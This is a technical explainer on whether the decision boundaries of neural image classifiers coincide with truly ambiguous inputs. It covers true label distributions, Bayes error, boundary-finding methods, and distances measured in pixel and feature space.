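# Do the decision boundaries of neural classifiers fall on ambiguous inputs?

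## What a decision boundary is and what makes an input ambiguous

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A digit classifier, for example, takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns one of the ten digits. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the answer switches from one class to another. Some of these inputs are plainly ambiguous, and a careful reader could not settle on one digit either. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten digit that some people may read as a 3 and others as a 5. Equal scores for 3 and 5 would be roughly correct for that image.

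Another way to reach the boundary is to start with a clearly written 3 and adjust its pixels little by little, each time lowering the network's score for 3 and raising its score for 5, until the two scores are equal. The altered image is then on the boundary, but a person may still see an ordinary 3. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) computed such points for a network that distinguishes photographs of ships from photographs of planes. The question is how much of a network's boundary consists of digits that people read both ways, and how much consists of images like the altered 3.

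### Scores, softmax and ties

A neural classifier computes one number for each class, the class score (or logit), and answers with the class whose score is highest. Most networks also turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If z_i is the score of class i, its softmax probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The exponential preserves the order of the scores, so, as *IPGuard* (2019) notes, a tie for the largest score is also a tie for the largest probability. The probabilities always add up to one, so an ordinary softmax network cannot output "none of these".

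*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which at least two classes tie for the highest score. Ties between lower-scoring classes don't count. If a digit classifier gives 3 a probability of 90% and gives 5 and 8 exactly 5% each, then 5 and 8 are tied, but the image is nowhere near a change of answer. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines a boundary point as one where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction. For a network whose scores vary continuously, every such point is also a tie for the highest score, but some ties are not switching points. A network could give two classes the same top score across a whole patch of inputs and always break the tie in favour of the same class, so a small enough change to an input in the middle of the patch would not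 switch the prediction. Such patches are unusual, so a tie for the highest score is an adequate definition.

"Close to the boundary" has two meanings that are easy to confuse because people use the word "margin" for both. The output margin is the gap between a model's two highest scores or probabilities at an input. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that moves it to the boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes the two, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary warn that the gap between softmax outputs can mislead as a measure of distance. In their ship-and-plane data, one image was 0.178 from the boundary and another was 2.14 from it, about twelve times as far.

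### The true label distribution

Whether an input really is hard to classify depends on the process that produces the labels, not on any model. Suppose the correct label of a handwritten digit is whatever its writer meant. Of all the times someone might produce a particular image, the writer would mean a 3 in some fraction and a 5 in another. These fractions are the true label distribution, P(y|x), the probability of class y given input x.

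The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable class under P(y|x). It still makes mistakes because a less probable class is sometimes the right one. Its error rate is called the Bayes error, and no classifier can have a lower one. For two classes, the Bayes error is the average, over all inputs, of the smaller of the two class probabilities. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, point out that the Bayes error is zero when the classes do not overlap. They expect it to be higher for medical images, which even medical technologists can disagree about, than for natural images.

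Whether an input is ambiguous depends on the information it contains, and adding information can remove the ambiguity. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when the input is a single measurement but separate completely when a second measurement is added. Similarly, a digit that nobody can read on its own may be obvious next to the rest of the postcode.

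Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if and only if more than one class has a probability above zero. As they point out, this is a property of the problem, whereas a decision boundary belongs to a particular model. But the definition is too broad. Many natural models of data, such as Gaussian distributions, give every class at least a tiny probability everywhere, which makes every input ambiguous, even the obvious ones. Weiss and colleagues used a stricter criterion when they generated ambiguous images of digits and clothing, keeping only images whose two class probabilities differed by at most 0.25 (for testing) or 0.4 (for training).

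Under a more useful, graded definition, an input is ambiguous when at least two classes each have a substantial probability under the true label distribution. The threshold for "substantial" is a choice, and any figure for how much of a boundary is ambiguous depends on it.

### An example with two bell curves

Let each input be a single number x. Inputs of class 1 follow a normal distribution with mean −1, inputs of class 2 follow one with mean +1, both have standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally frequent. By Bayes' rule the probability of class 2 at x is the height of the class 2 curve divided by the sum of both heights. The heights are proportional to exp(−(x−1)²/2) and exp(−(x+1)²/2), and after cancelling the common factors one gets

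P(class 2 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)).

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) proves the general version for two such classes in any number of dimensions. The probability is 1/(1 + exp(−αr)), where r is the signed distance from the surface halfway between the two means and α is the distance between the means divided by the variance. Here α is 2.

The two classes are equally likely at x = 0, so the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts class 2 above zero and class 1 below. Inputs of class 1 fall above zero 15.9% of the time, and inputs of class 2 fall below zero equally often, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. At x = 1, the centre of class 2, there is still a 12% chance that the label is class 1. At x = 3 the chance is about a quarter of a percent. It never reaches zero, so the whole line is ambiguous under the literal definition of Weiss and colleagues. With their looser cut-off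 of 0.4, the ambiguous inputs are those between −0.42 and +0.42, about 20% of the total. With the stricter cut-off of 0.25, they are those between −0.26 and +0.26, about 12%.

Now suppose that training leaves a model's boundary at 0.5, where the true probability of class 2 is 73%. The model gets 6.7% of class 1 inputs wrong, which is fewer than before, but 30.9% of class 2 inputs, for an overall error of 18.8%. It rates the two classes as equally likely at an input that counts as clear under either cut-off.

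| Model's boundary | P(class 2) at the boundary | Error rate | Boundary input ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 50% | 15.9% | yes, a true tie |
| x = 0.2 | 60% | 16.3% | yes, under both cut-offs |
| x = 0.5 | 73% | 18.8% | no |

Placing the boundary at 0.2 lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Accuracy measured on 10,000 test inputs has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points in this range, so the drop would be hard to detect. A near-optimal error rate is therefore weak evidence about exactly where the boundary lies.

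### Three senses of "coincide"

The claim that boundaries and ambiguous inputs coincide could mean any of the following:

- The boundary lies inside the ambiguous region, so every input on it is ambiguous.
- Ambiguous inputs lie near the boundary.
- The boundary is exactly the set of true ties, the inputs at which the two most probable classes are equally probable.

Even in simple cases, one of these can be true without the others. In the example, a boundary at 0.2 lies inside the ambiguous region but misses the true tie. The claim about nearness can fail even for a perfect classifier. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a case with two groups of inputs that do not overlap, where each label is flipped with a fixed probability. If that probability is 40%, every input is ambiguous, 60 to 40,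 yet the Bayes-optimal classifier gives one answer throughout each group and can switch anywhere in the empty gap between them. The gap can be any width, so no real input needs to be on or near the boundary.

Whether an input counts as near the boundary also depends on the measure used. If a model has learned P(y|x) correctly, its output margin is small at every input where two classes are almost equally probable. The distance from such an input to the boundary also depends on how quickly the probability changes with x. In the bell-curve example, the probability of class 2 reaches 70% at a distance of 0.42 from the tie. Tripling the standard deviation divides α by nine, which moves the 70% point to a distance of 3.8.

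Weiss and colleagues expect ambiguous inputs to lie close to the boundary of a well-trained classifier, and they argue that the boundary should run through such inputs. If ambiguous inputs fill the space between the clear members of two classes, a boundary that leaves this space misclassifies some clear inputs. For example, the model with its boundary at 0.5 assigns inputs between 0.42 and 0.5 to class 1, although they belong to class 2 with a probability above 70%. But if the space between the classes is empty or contains only images that are not digits, the boundary can lie anywhere in it without misclassifying any real input.

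For the decision boundary to match the true ties exactly, stronger conditions must hold. Panahi and colleagues show that at any given input the average cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label) is lowest when the model's probability equals the true one. If class 2 has a true probability of 73%, for example, the average loss is lowest when the model also gives it 73%. A network would therefore recover P(y|x), including the true ties, if it were flexible enough to represent it, if training reached the lowest possible loss over the whole population of inputs, and if inputs occurred throughout the space. Real training uses only a finite sample of that population. Images also fail the last condition, because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static and never occur as data. Outside the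 data support, the region where real inputs of the task occur, the training loss does not directly determine where the boundary should go.

### What can lie on a boundary

An input on the boundary may be ambiguous, like the digit that people read both as a 3 and as a 5. It may be clear but misjudged, meaning that one class is in fact far more probable than the rest, but the model gives its top two classes equal probability. The point x = 0.5 in the example is of this kind, and so is the altered 3 if everyone still reads it as a 3. The best-known misjudged inputs are adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered so that they cross the boundary. Or the input may be invalid, meaning that it belongs to none of the classes. Visual noise has no correct digit, but a softmax network must still divide 100% probability among the ten digits, and two of them can tie for the highest share.

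Weiss and colleagues found all three when they looked for ambiguous digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took the 300 test images, out of 10,000, on which a classifier's probabilities were most spread out, and picked out by eye 18 that seemed possibly ambiguous. Of the other 282, some were invalid and some were good digits that the model had failed to recognise with any confidence. The selection was subjective, and spread-out probabilities are not quite the same as a tie. Still, searching where the model was undecided turned up few ambiguous images.

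### Uncertainty in the task and uncertainty from limited learning

This distinction is usually described as aleatoric versus epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the task itself and remains even for someone who knows P(y|x) perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing P(y|x). Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

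An ambiguous input on the boundary reflects aleatoric uncertainty, while a clear one reflects an epistemic failure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman identify two sources of such failure. The best model of the chosen type may still differ from the Bayes-optimal classifier, or training on limited data may have missed that best model. The boundary at 0.5 could have arisen from either source. Invalid inputs fit this scheme poorly because they have no correct label to be uncertain about.

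Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbook accounts often say it does. In Young's construction, the input is either 0 or 1, and all the training data come from input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit determines the label at input 1 but has no effect on input 0. More examples at 0 therefore give no information about the label at 1, though a single example at 1 would reveal it. Similarly, a stretch of decision boundary outside the support of the training distribution may stay misplaced however much more data one collects from that distribution.

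Some researchers would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" altogether. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the terms lump together several distinct quantities and that the literature often confuses a model's predictions with the process that generated the data. The second complaint is the important one for decision boundaries, because a 50:50 output describes the model and does not show that the input is ambiguous, even if the model's probabilities are reliable on average. Ushio and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns 50% probability to every input when the two classes are equally frequent and do not overlap. This model is perfectly calibrated, because half of the inputs belong to each class, but every input lies on its decision boundary even though none is ambiguous.

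### Human votes as a stand-in

For real images nobody knows P(y|x), so researchers usually ask several people to label each image and treat the shares of their votes as an estimate. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, measure how divided the votes are by the entropy of the shares, −Σ p_i log p_i, divided by log K, where K is the number of classes. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all K classes. If seven people label a face "surprise" and three label it "fear", out of eight possible emotions, the value is 0.29. A vote can have higher entropy than another and yet be further from a tie. With eight classes, an even split between two of them scores 0.33, while a vote of six for one class and one each for four others scores 0.59. The same formula applied to a model's softmax probabilities gives its predictive entropy.

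Votes are also a small sample. If voters are equally likely to give an image either of two labels, ten independent votes will split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

A larger difficulty is that voters may face a different task from the one that produced the labels. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10H adds about 50 human votes for each of its test images. Ushio and colleagues explain that the makers of CIFAR-10 found full-size pictures by searching the internet for the class name and then shrank them, while the CIFAR-10H voters saw only the shrunken versions. They used the votes to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, for telling animals from everything else. The estimate was above the 0.05% test error of an actual network, so they conclude that the votes overstate the uncertainty in the original labels.

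Researchers also disagree about what divided votes mean. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, judged annotators against their self-evaluations and found that disagreement mostly reflected stable tendencies of the annotators, though some items were harder than others for everyone. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues instead that where expert annotators persistently disagree, the distribution of their answers is itself the ground truth. Which view is right seems to depend on the task. Whether a message is polite is largely a matter of how people take it, so the votes of a representative group estimate P(y|x) directly. But what digit a writer meant, or whether a scan shows a tumour, is a fact that voters can all get wrong, so neither a unanimous nor a divided vote establishes whether such an input is ambiguous.

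## How boundary points are found and the boundary's shape is measured

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. In the space of all such lists, the decision boundary is usually a surface of 3,071 dimensions. A randomly chosen input will almost never lie exactly on it, and nobody can map all of it. Researchers therefore search for individual boundary points, and the points they find depend on where they start and how they search.

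### Bisection between two inputs

The simplest method starts from two images that the network classifies differently, such as a ship and a plane, and averages them pixel by pixel. If the network classifies the average as a ship, the average replaces the ship image, and if it classifies it as a plane, the average replaces the plane image. The new pair is still classified differently but is half as far apart, and the step can be repeated any number of times. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) gives a bound on the error. If the two images start no more than 1 apart, the point reached after α halvings is within 1/2^α of the boundary, so ten halvings bring it within 0.001.

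With two classes and scores that vary continuously, bisection always works, because the order of the two scores reverses somewhere along the line. With more classes, the classifier may assign the midpoint to a third class, such as "bird". The line still crosses a boundary, but it may contain no point where ship and plane tie for the top score.

Bisection finds one crossing, which need not be the only one or the one nearest to either image. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network for classifying ships and planes, the line between most pairs of images crossed the boundary once, but some lines crossed it several times. This happened more often between test images than between training images. Of the lines between two correctly classified ships in the test set, 11% left the ship region. Bisection misses these crossings because it starts only from two images that the network classifies differently.

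Every point it finds is a weighted average of two images. If the two images are photographs of different things, the average looks like a double exposure.

### Searching for the nearest boundary point

A second family of methods starts from one image and looks for the smallest change that brings it to the boundary. For a linear classifier there is a formula. If the score of class i is f_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i, where w_i is a list of weights and b_i a constant, the distance from x to the tie between classes i and j is

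(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

The numerator is the gap between the scores, and the denominator is how fast that gap changes as the input moves. A neural network is not linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation around any input. The DeepFool algorithm (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) uses this approximation to estimate which tie is nearest, steps towards it, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. The length of the total change to the input is an upper limit on the boundary distance, because a shorter route may exist.

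Yousefzadeh and O'Leary treat the search as an optimisation problem instead. For an image x that the network assigns to class i, they look for the input x′ that

minimises ‖x′ − x‖, subject to p_i(x′) = p_j(x′) ≥ p_k(x′) for every other class k.

They call a solution a flip point. The constraint puts it exactly on the boundary, whereas an adversarial attack usually stops somewhere beyond. A flip point may not be the nearest boundary point, because the problem can have several local solutions and no algorithm guarantees finding the nearest one. The solvers they tried almost always gave the same result, and for fewer than 5% of images some found a closer point than others.

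Flip points can also be used to check methods that need less computation. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary applied the linear estimate once, at the original image, it gave about half the true distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and a twentieth or less for some images farther away. Following the gradient's direction until the classification changed was much more accurate, with distances averaging 1.06 times those of the flip points. For 7% of the images, though, this search left the range of valid pixel values before it reached a boundary. For one image of a ship, a standard attack that maximises the score of the wrong class within a fixed distance returned an image nearly three times as far away as the flip point.

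All these searches tend to find boundary points near the starting image. If that image is clear and the boundary is very close to it, the point they find will almost certainly look like the same clear image.

### Why a small output margin need not mean a short distance

The formula for linear classifiers also explains why output margin and boundary distance can rank inputs differently. Suppose that the input is a single number x and that three classes have the scores

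A: 0, B: 10x − 10, C: −x − 3.

The classifier predicts A between x = −3 and x = 1, C below that range and B above it. B's score changes ten times as fast as C's, so a short move in x can close a large gap between the scores of A and B.

| Input | Scores of A, B, C | Probability of A | Output margin | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0, −5, −3.5 | 96% | 3.5 | 0.5 (to B) |
| x = −1.5 | 0, −25, −1.5 | 82% | 1.5 | 1.5 (to C) |

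The first input has the larger output margin and the higher probability, yet it is three times closer to the boundary. Its runner-up is C, but its nearest boundary is the one with B. A search for ties that used only the two highest scores would move toward the boundary with C instead.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared output margin with boundary distance in 32 image classifiers. All had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to raise the loss. For each classifier, they estimated the boundary distances of 10,000 test images with an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. They then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by margin using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings order every pair of images the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely.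 It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, but only 0.43 and 0.28 for the other two. Ignoring tied ranks, the rankings agree on about 92% of pairs when τ is 0.85 and 64% when it is 0.28, compared with 50% for guessing.

The output margin is often a usable substitute for distance to the boundary in adversarially trained networks, but one has to check it for each network. The result does not carry over to ordinary networks. Ngnawé and colleagues left those out because nearly all images lie so close to the boundary that ranking the images seemed to them to have little meaning.

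### Near-ties that resemble real data

Neither bisection nor nearest-point search tries to produce an input that could plausibly occur. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, set themselves two requirements: the network's probabilities for two chosen classes should be as close as possible, and the input should resemble real ones. Their method, DeepDIG, uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. To find ties between 3 and 5, it proceeds as follows:

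1. Train an autoencoder on images of 3s so that it reproduces each one as closely as possible but with changes that make the classifier answer "5". A weight in the loss sets the balance between the two aims.
2. Train a second autoencoder on the output of the first, so that the classifier answers "3" again.
3. Bisect between the two altered images until the probabilities of 3 and 5 differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001.

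The method then repeats the procedure starting from 5s. The first step alone is not enough because it produces adversarial examples, which lie near the boundary but on the far side of it. Bisection fails if a midpoint falls into a third class. When it succeeds, the resulting point is certain to be a near-tie, but it may not resemble real data. The loss only rewards closeness to the original image, so DeepDIG tends to find slightly altered 3s and 5s, much as nearest-point search does.

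*BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from a generative model instead of particular images. The model is a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and the method searches for lists whose images get a chosen confidence from the classifier. For a tie between two classes, the target confidence is 50% for each. The search is a random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo) that spends more time on lists that are probable under the generative model and whose images come close to the target. In the long run, the walk would sample near-ties in proportion to how common they are under the generative model, but the 2,000 steps used here can miss some.

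The search's results depended heavily on the generative model. With a variational autoencoder, which tends to produce blurry images, it found ties for 38 of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, though not for 0 and 7, for example. It rarely found ties with a generative adversarial network, whose images are sharper and more realistic. To check whether the random walk simply did not work with the adversarial network, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to be undecided, giving every 0 equal probabilities of being a 0 or a 1, every 1 equal probabilities of being a 1 or a 2, and so on. The search then succeeded for all ten pairs with the same network. They conclude that an ordinary classifier rarely produces ties on sharp, realistic digits.

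The test set supports the same conclusion. Of 10,000 MNIST test images, the classifier gave only 12 a probability between 40% and 60% for each of two digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the number was 162. The ties from the blurry model are harder to interpret. Blur can make an image ambiguous by removing the strokes that distinguish two digits, but it can also produce a shape that nobody would write. Booth and colleagues note that people could readily classify some of their examples.

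### Exact slices

The methods so far return single points, whereas *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes every boundary point within a chosen two-dimensional flat slice of the input space. It relies on the network being piecewise linear, as many are. For example, many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the input space into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. The boundary inside a region is therefore flat, and it crosses the slice in a straight line.

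SplineCam finds the decision boundary within a chosen slice of input space, such as the plane through three images. It first works out the lines along which units in the first layer switch between zero and positive values. These lines cut the slice into regions, and SplineCam repeats the process within each region for each later layer. In the final regions, it solves for the lines where the top scores tie. The result is exact up to rounding error, and the method doesn't rely on sampling, which could miss a crossing. But it needs piecewise linear units, and a plane is a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions. It also took around seven minutes to find about 1,000 regions in a network with 138 million parameters.

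In a plane through three images, every boundary point is a linear combination of the three. Humayun and colleagues show boundary points between tops and trousers from Fashion-MNIST that have recognisable features of both, and they take this as a sign of a good boundary. In an MNIST network, some of their boundary points between 2 and 3 clearly look like a 3. The network had misclassified one of the 3s in that plane as a 2, so the boundary had to pass between two 3s. Even within one method, what a boundary point looks like depends on the images that define the plane.

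### Distances in pixels and distances in features

All the distances above are between lists of pixel values. One can also measure distance between features, the shorter list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes for each image. The class scores are linear functions of the features, so the boundary in feature space consists of flat pieces, and it is easy to compute a boundary point that is guaranteed to be the nearest.

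Pixel distance and feature distance differ because the layers between pixels and features stretch some directions and compress others. A tiny change to the pixels in the right direction can move the features a long way, while two quite different images can have the same features. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, studied this in a CIFAR-10 network with 64 features. Pixel and feature distances have no common unit, so he measured each relative to the training data in the same space. The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of training images (or of their features), with non-negative weights that add up to one. Every test image lay outside the hull in both spaces.

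In pixel space, an image is usually very close to the boundary and much farther from the hull. In feature space, 78.3% of test images were closer to the hull than to the boundary. The first test image, a cat, was 0.508 from the hull and 2.546 from the nearest boundary, which was with "bird". When Yousefzadeh replaced each test image with the nearest point of the hull in pixel space, the network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. Doing the same in feature space did not change the accuracy.

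An adversarial example shows how strong the stretching is. In feature space, one test image was 2.494 from the nearest boundary, and a small adversarial change to its pixels reduced that distance to 0.0001. Yousefzadeh also computed an image whose features match the boundary point nearest to the cat, and it looked very different from the original. The nearest boundary point can therefore look unchanged or very different, depending on whether distance is measured in pixel space or feature space.

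The output margin is closer to a feature distance than to a pixel distance, because dividing the score gap between classes i and j by ‖w_i − w_j‖ gives the distance in feature space to where their scores tie. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that output margin and pixel distance agree when the earlier layers roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary.

Being near the boundary in feature space does not show that an image is ambiguous either. Yousefzadeh describes a photograph of a bird with parallel wires above and below it that was 0.3745 from the boundary and 2.143 from the hull. Erasing the wires moved it to 1.225 from the boundary and 0.605 from the hull. He calls the original ambiguous from the model's perspective. But the bird is the same in both versions, and no training image had similar wires, so the original seems to have been near the boundary because its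 background was unfamiliar, not because it was unclear what the picture shows.

### Many directions from the same image

A nearest-point search gives one direction from an image to the boundary. That direction might lead to a rare spike or pocket, with the boundary far away everywhere else. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for many directions from the same image. They first found the smallest change that made the network misclassify the image, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then the smallest at right angles to both, and continued until they had 50. They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. They used two network architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version.

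The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. The table, calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report, shows how many images out of 100 reached the boundary within a given distance along the first direction and along the tenth.

| Training | Distance | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 12 |
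| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 89 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away, but the distance still grew slowly from one direction to the next. The changes became visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one. For an ordinary network, a typical photograph therefore has boundary points that look just like it in at least 50 perpendicular directions. The researchers judged this by eye and did not test it with observers.

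The boundary could still have been far away between these directions, so Paiton and colleagues picked 100 random directions in the space spanned by the perpendicular ones and used bisection to find the boundary along each. The distance mostly changed smoothly, but in a minority of cases the boundary was much farther away between the original directions than along them. They excluded crossings at invalid pixel values, which for the ordinary network could be up to 60% of the sampled directions. They conclude that the nearby boundary is a large, continuous surface and not a set of isolated pockets or sharp protrusions. The search stopped at 50 perpendicular directions, fewer than 2% of the 3,072 possible, because of the computation required. Because the search is greedy and approximate, the distances it found are upper limits.

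The pattern was less clear on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The distances were much larger, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Most pixels in these images are already fully black or white, which leaves little room for change.

Curvature measures how strongly the boundary bends at a point in each direction along it. A flat surface has curvature 0 in every direction, and a sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r. Paiton and colleagues computed these curvatures for 50 of the images and ten directions from each. They used smooth units in place of ReLUs because a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces and has no curvature except at its creases. They compared boundary points between a test image and an adversarial version of it with boundary points between two test images.

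On average, the boundary was more strongly curved near adversarial examples than between two test images. In the ordinary network, its mean curvature near adversarial examples tended to be negative, which in the paper's convention means that it bows away from the image. It also bent much more within the space of directions the search found than within random spaces of the same size. Adversarial training made both kinds of boundary flatter, especially close to the images. Architecture and test accuracy mattered much less than the type of training.

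The paper also argues that earlier curvature formulas were wrong because they gave incorrect values for spheres. This criticism seems overstated for the formula by Poole and colleagues (2016). The errors reported for it are exactly those that would result if it gave the right curvature in every direction along the surface and added a single zero for the direction perpendicular to it. An extra zero makes hardly any difference among thousands of curvatures.

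Finally, Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong classes the 50 directions led to. After adversarial training, the wrong answers were spread more evenly over the classes for eight of the ten original classes in the smaller architecture and six of the ten in the larger one. For a deer in the smaller network, for example, the entropy of the nearby classes rose from 1.41 to 1.98, where an even spread over all nine wrong classes would give about 2.2. They interpreted this as a weaker link between the classes that are nearby and the classes that are similar in meaning, though the changes themselves seemed more meaningful to them. In the adversarially trained network, ships that became "cars" acquired shapes resembling wheels, and one ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance. But a horse altered by 1.2 was still plainly a horse. Adversarial training can thus make some boundary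 points look more mixed, but we can't tell which ones from the length of the change.

### Different searches sample different parts of the boundary

There is no neutral way to pick a typical boundary point. Burfitt and colleagues make the choice explicit when they estimate the area of a network's decision boundary. They draw random points from a region of the input space, take one small gradient-based step from each, and count how often the predicted class changes. For small steps, the fraction that change class is roughly proportional to the boundary's area in that region, although a step in a poor direction can miss a nearby boundary. They propose three regions: the whole space of possible pixel values, the surroundings of the training images, and the surroundings of points found by bisection between classes. They point out that measuring over the whole space mostly captures structure unrelated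 to the task.

The same choice affects whether the boundary appears to fall on ambiguous inputs. A nearest-point search from a clear 3 may end at an image that everyone still reads as a 3, which suggests that the boundary runs through unambiguous inputs. Bisection between that 3 and a clear 5 may end at a faint 3 overlaid on a faint 5, which suggests that the boundary runs through ambiguous inputs, or through images that are not digits at all. Both points can lie on the boundary of the same network. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature and found that these two parts also differ in shape, so measuring one part is no substitute for measuring the other.

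Searches that aim for realistic inputs, including test generators that search the frontier and samplers built on diffusion models, also favor some boundary points over others. The measured share of boundary points that are ambiguous therefore applies only to the search method, starting images and trained network used, since another training run may put the boundary elsewhere.

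## The view that the boundary marks ambiguous inputs

The simplest account of a decision boundary is that it lies where the classes really are hard to tell apart. On this view, a network that has learned to classify digits scores 3 and 5 equally only on images that could be either digit. One argument for this view starts from what training minimises, and another from how the classes adjoin each other in the input space. Both arguments hold if their premises are true.

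### What the training loss rewards

Take a single input x. Let q_i be the true probability of class i given x, and p_i the probability the model gives that class. The label is i in a fraction q_i of cases, and the loss is then −log p_i, so the expected cross-entropy loss at x is −Σ q_i log p_i. Subtracting and adding Σ q_i log q_i gives

−Σ q_i log p_i = −Σ q_i log q_i + Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i).

The term −Σ q_i log q_i is the entropy of the true label distribution, which no model can change. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and therefore

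Σ q_i log(p_i / q_i) ≤ Σ q_i (p_i / q_i − 1) = Σ p_i − Σ q_i ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the classes with q_i above zero. The left-hand side is minus the divergence. Since log t equals t − 1 only at t = 1, the divergence is zero only if p_i = q_i for every class.

In the bell-curve example, class 2 has a true probability of 73% at x = 0.5. A model that predicts this probability has an expected loss of 0.58 at that point (using natural logarithms), all of which is entropy. A model whose boundary lies at x = 0.5 gives each class 50% and has an expected loss of 0.69 there. The extra 0.11 is divergence, which a better model could remove.

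The average loss over all inputs is lowest when the model matches the true probabilities everywhere, except perhaps on a set of inputs that has probability zero. Panahi and colleagues use continuity to rule out this exception. If the model and the true probabilities both vary continuously and differ at one point, they also differ throughout a small neighbourhood of it. If every neighbourhood has positive probability, this difference raises the average loss. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore has ties between classes exactly where the true probabilities are tied. The same is true of models trained on the squared error of their probabilities.

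In a small problem, a trained network's boundary can lie close to the true one, where the two classes are equally likely. Panahi and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on 20,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters in the plane. Its boundary lay on average 0.02 from the true one, and at that distance the class probabilities are still about 51 to 49.

### Why a correct classifier switches among ambiguous inputs

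The other argument needs only correct answers, not correct probabilities. It is the reasoning behind a sketch by Weiss and colleagues in which a band of ambiguous inputs separates two classes. Call an input clear if its most probable class leads every other class by more than some cut-off, such as 0.4, and ambiguous otherwise. The premises are:

- A continuous path of valid inputs leads from a clear 3 to a clear 5.
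- The true label distribution varies continuously along the path.
- The classifier gives the most probable class at every clear input on the path.

Inputs on the path that are close enough to a clear 3 are also clear 3s, because class 3's lead in probability changes continuously. The classifier outputs "3" for all of them, so its output cannot change there. The same reasoning applies to every other clear input, so the output can change only at an ambiguous one. It must change somewhere, because it is "3" at one end of the path and "5" at the other. The path must contain ambiguous inputs, because the most probable class changes along it, and two classes tie where that happens.

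The assumption of continuity limits where the argument applies. If the task is to say whether a disc is wider than ten pixels, the correct label changes abruptly from one class to the other, with no ambiguous inputs in between. The argument also doesn't apply if the classes are separated by a gap that contains no valid inputs, because then no path of valid inputs connects them.

The premise about correct answers is the hardest to satisfy, since it must hold for every clear input on the path. If the network classifies even one clear 3 as a 5, the boundary can fall outside the ambiguous region. Weiss and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration of what may happen. They note that clear inputs between the boundary and the ambiguous region are misclassified, and that adding them to the training set would improve the classifier.

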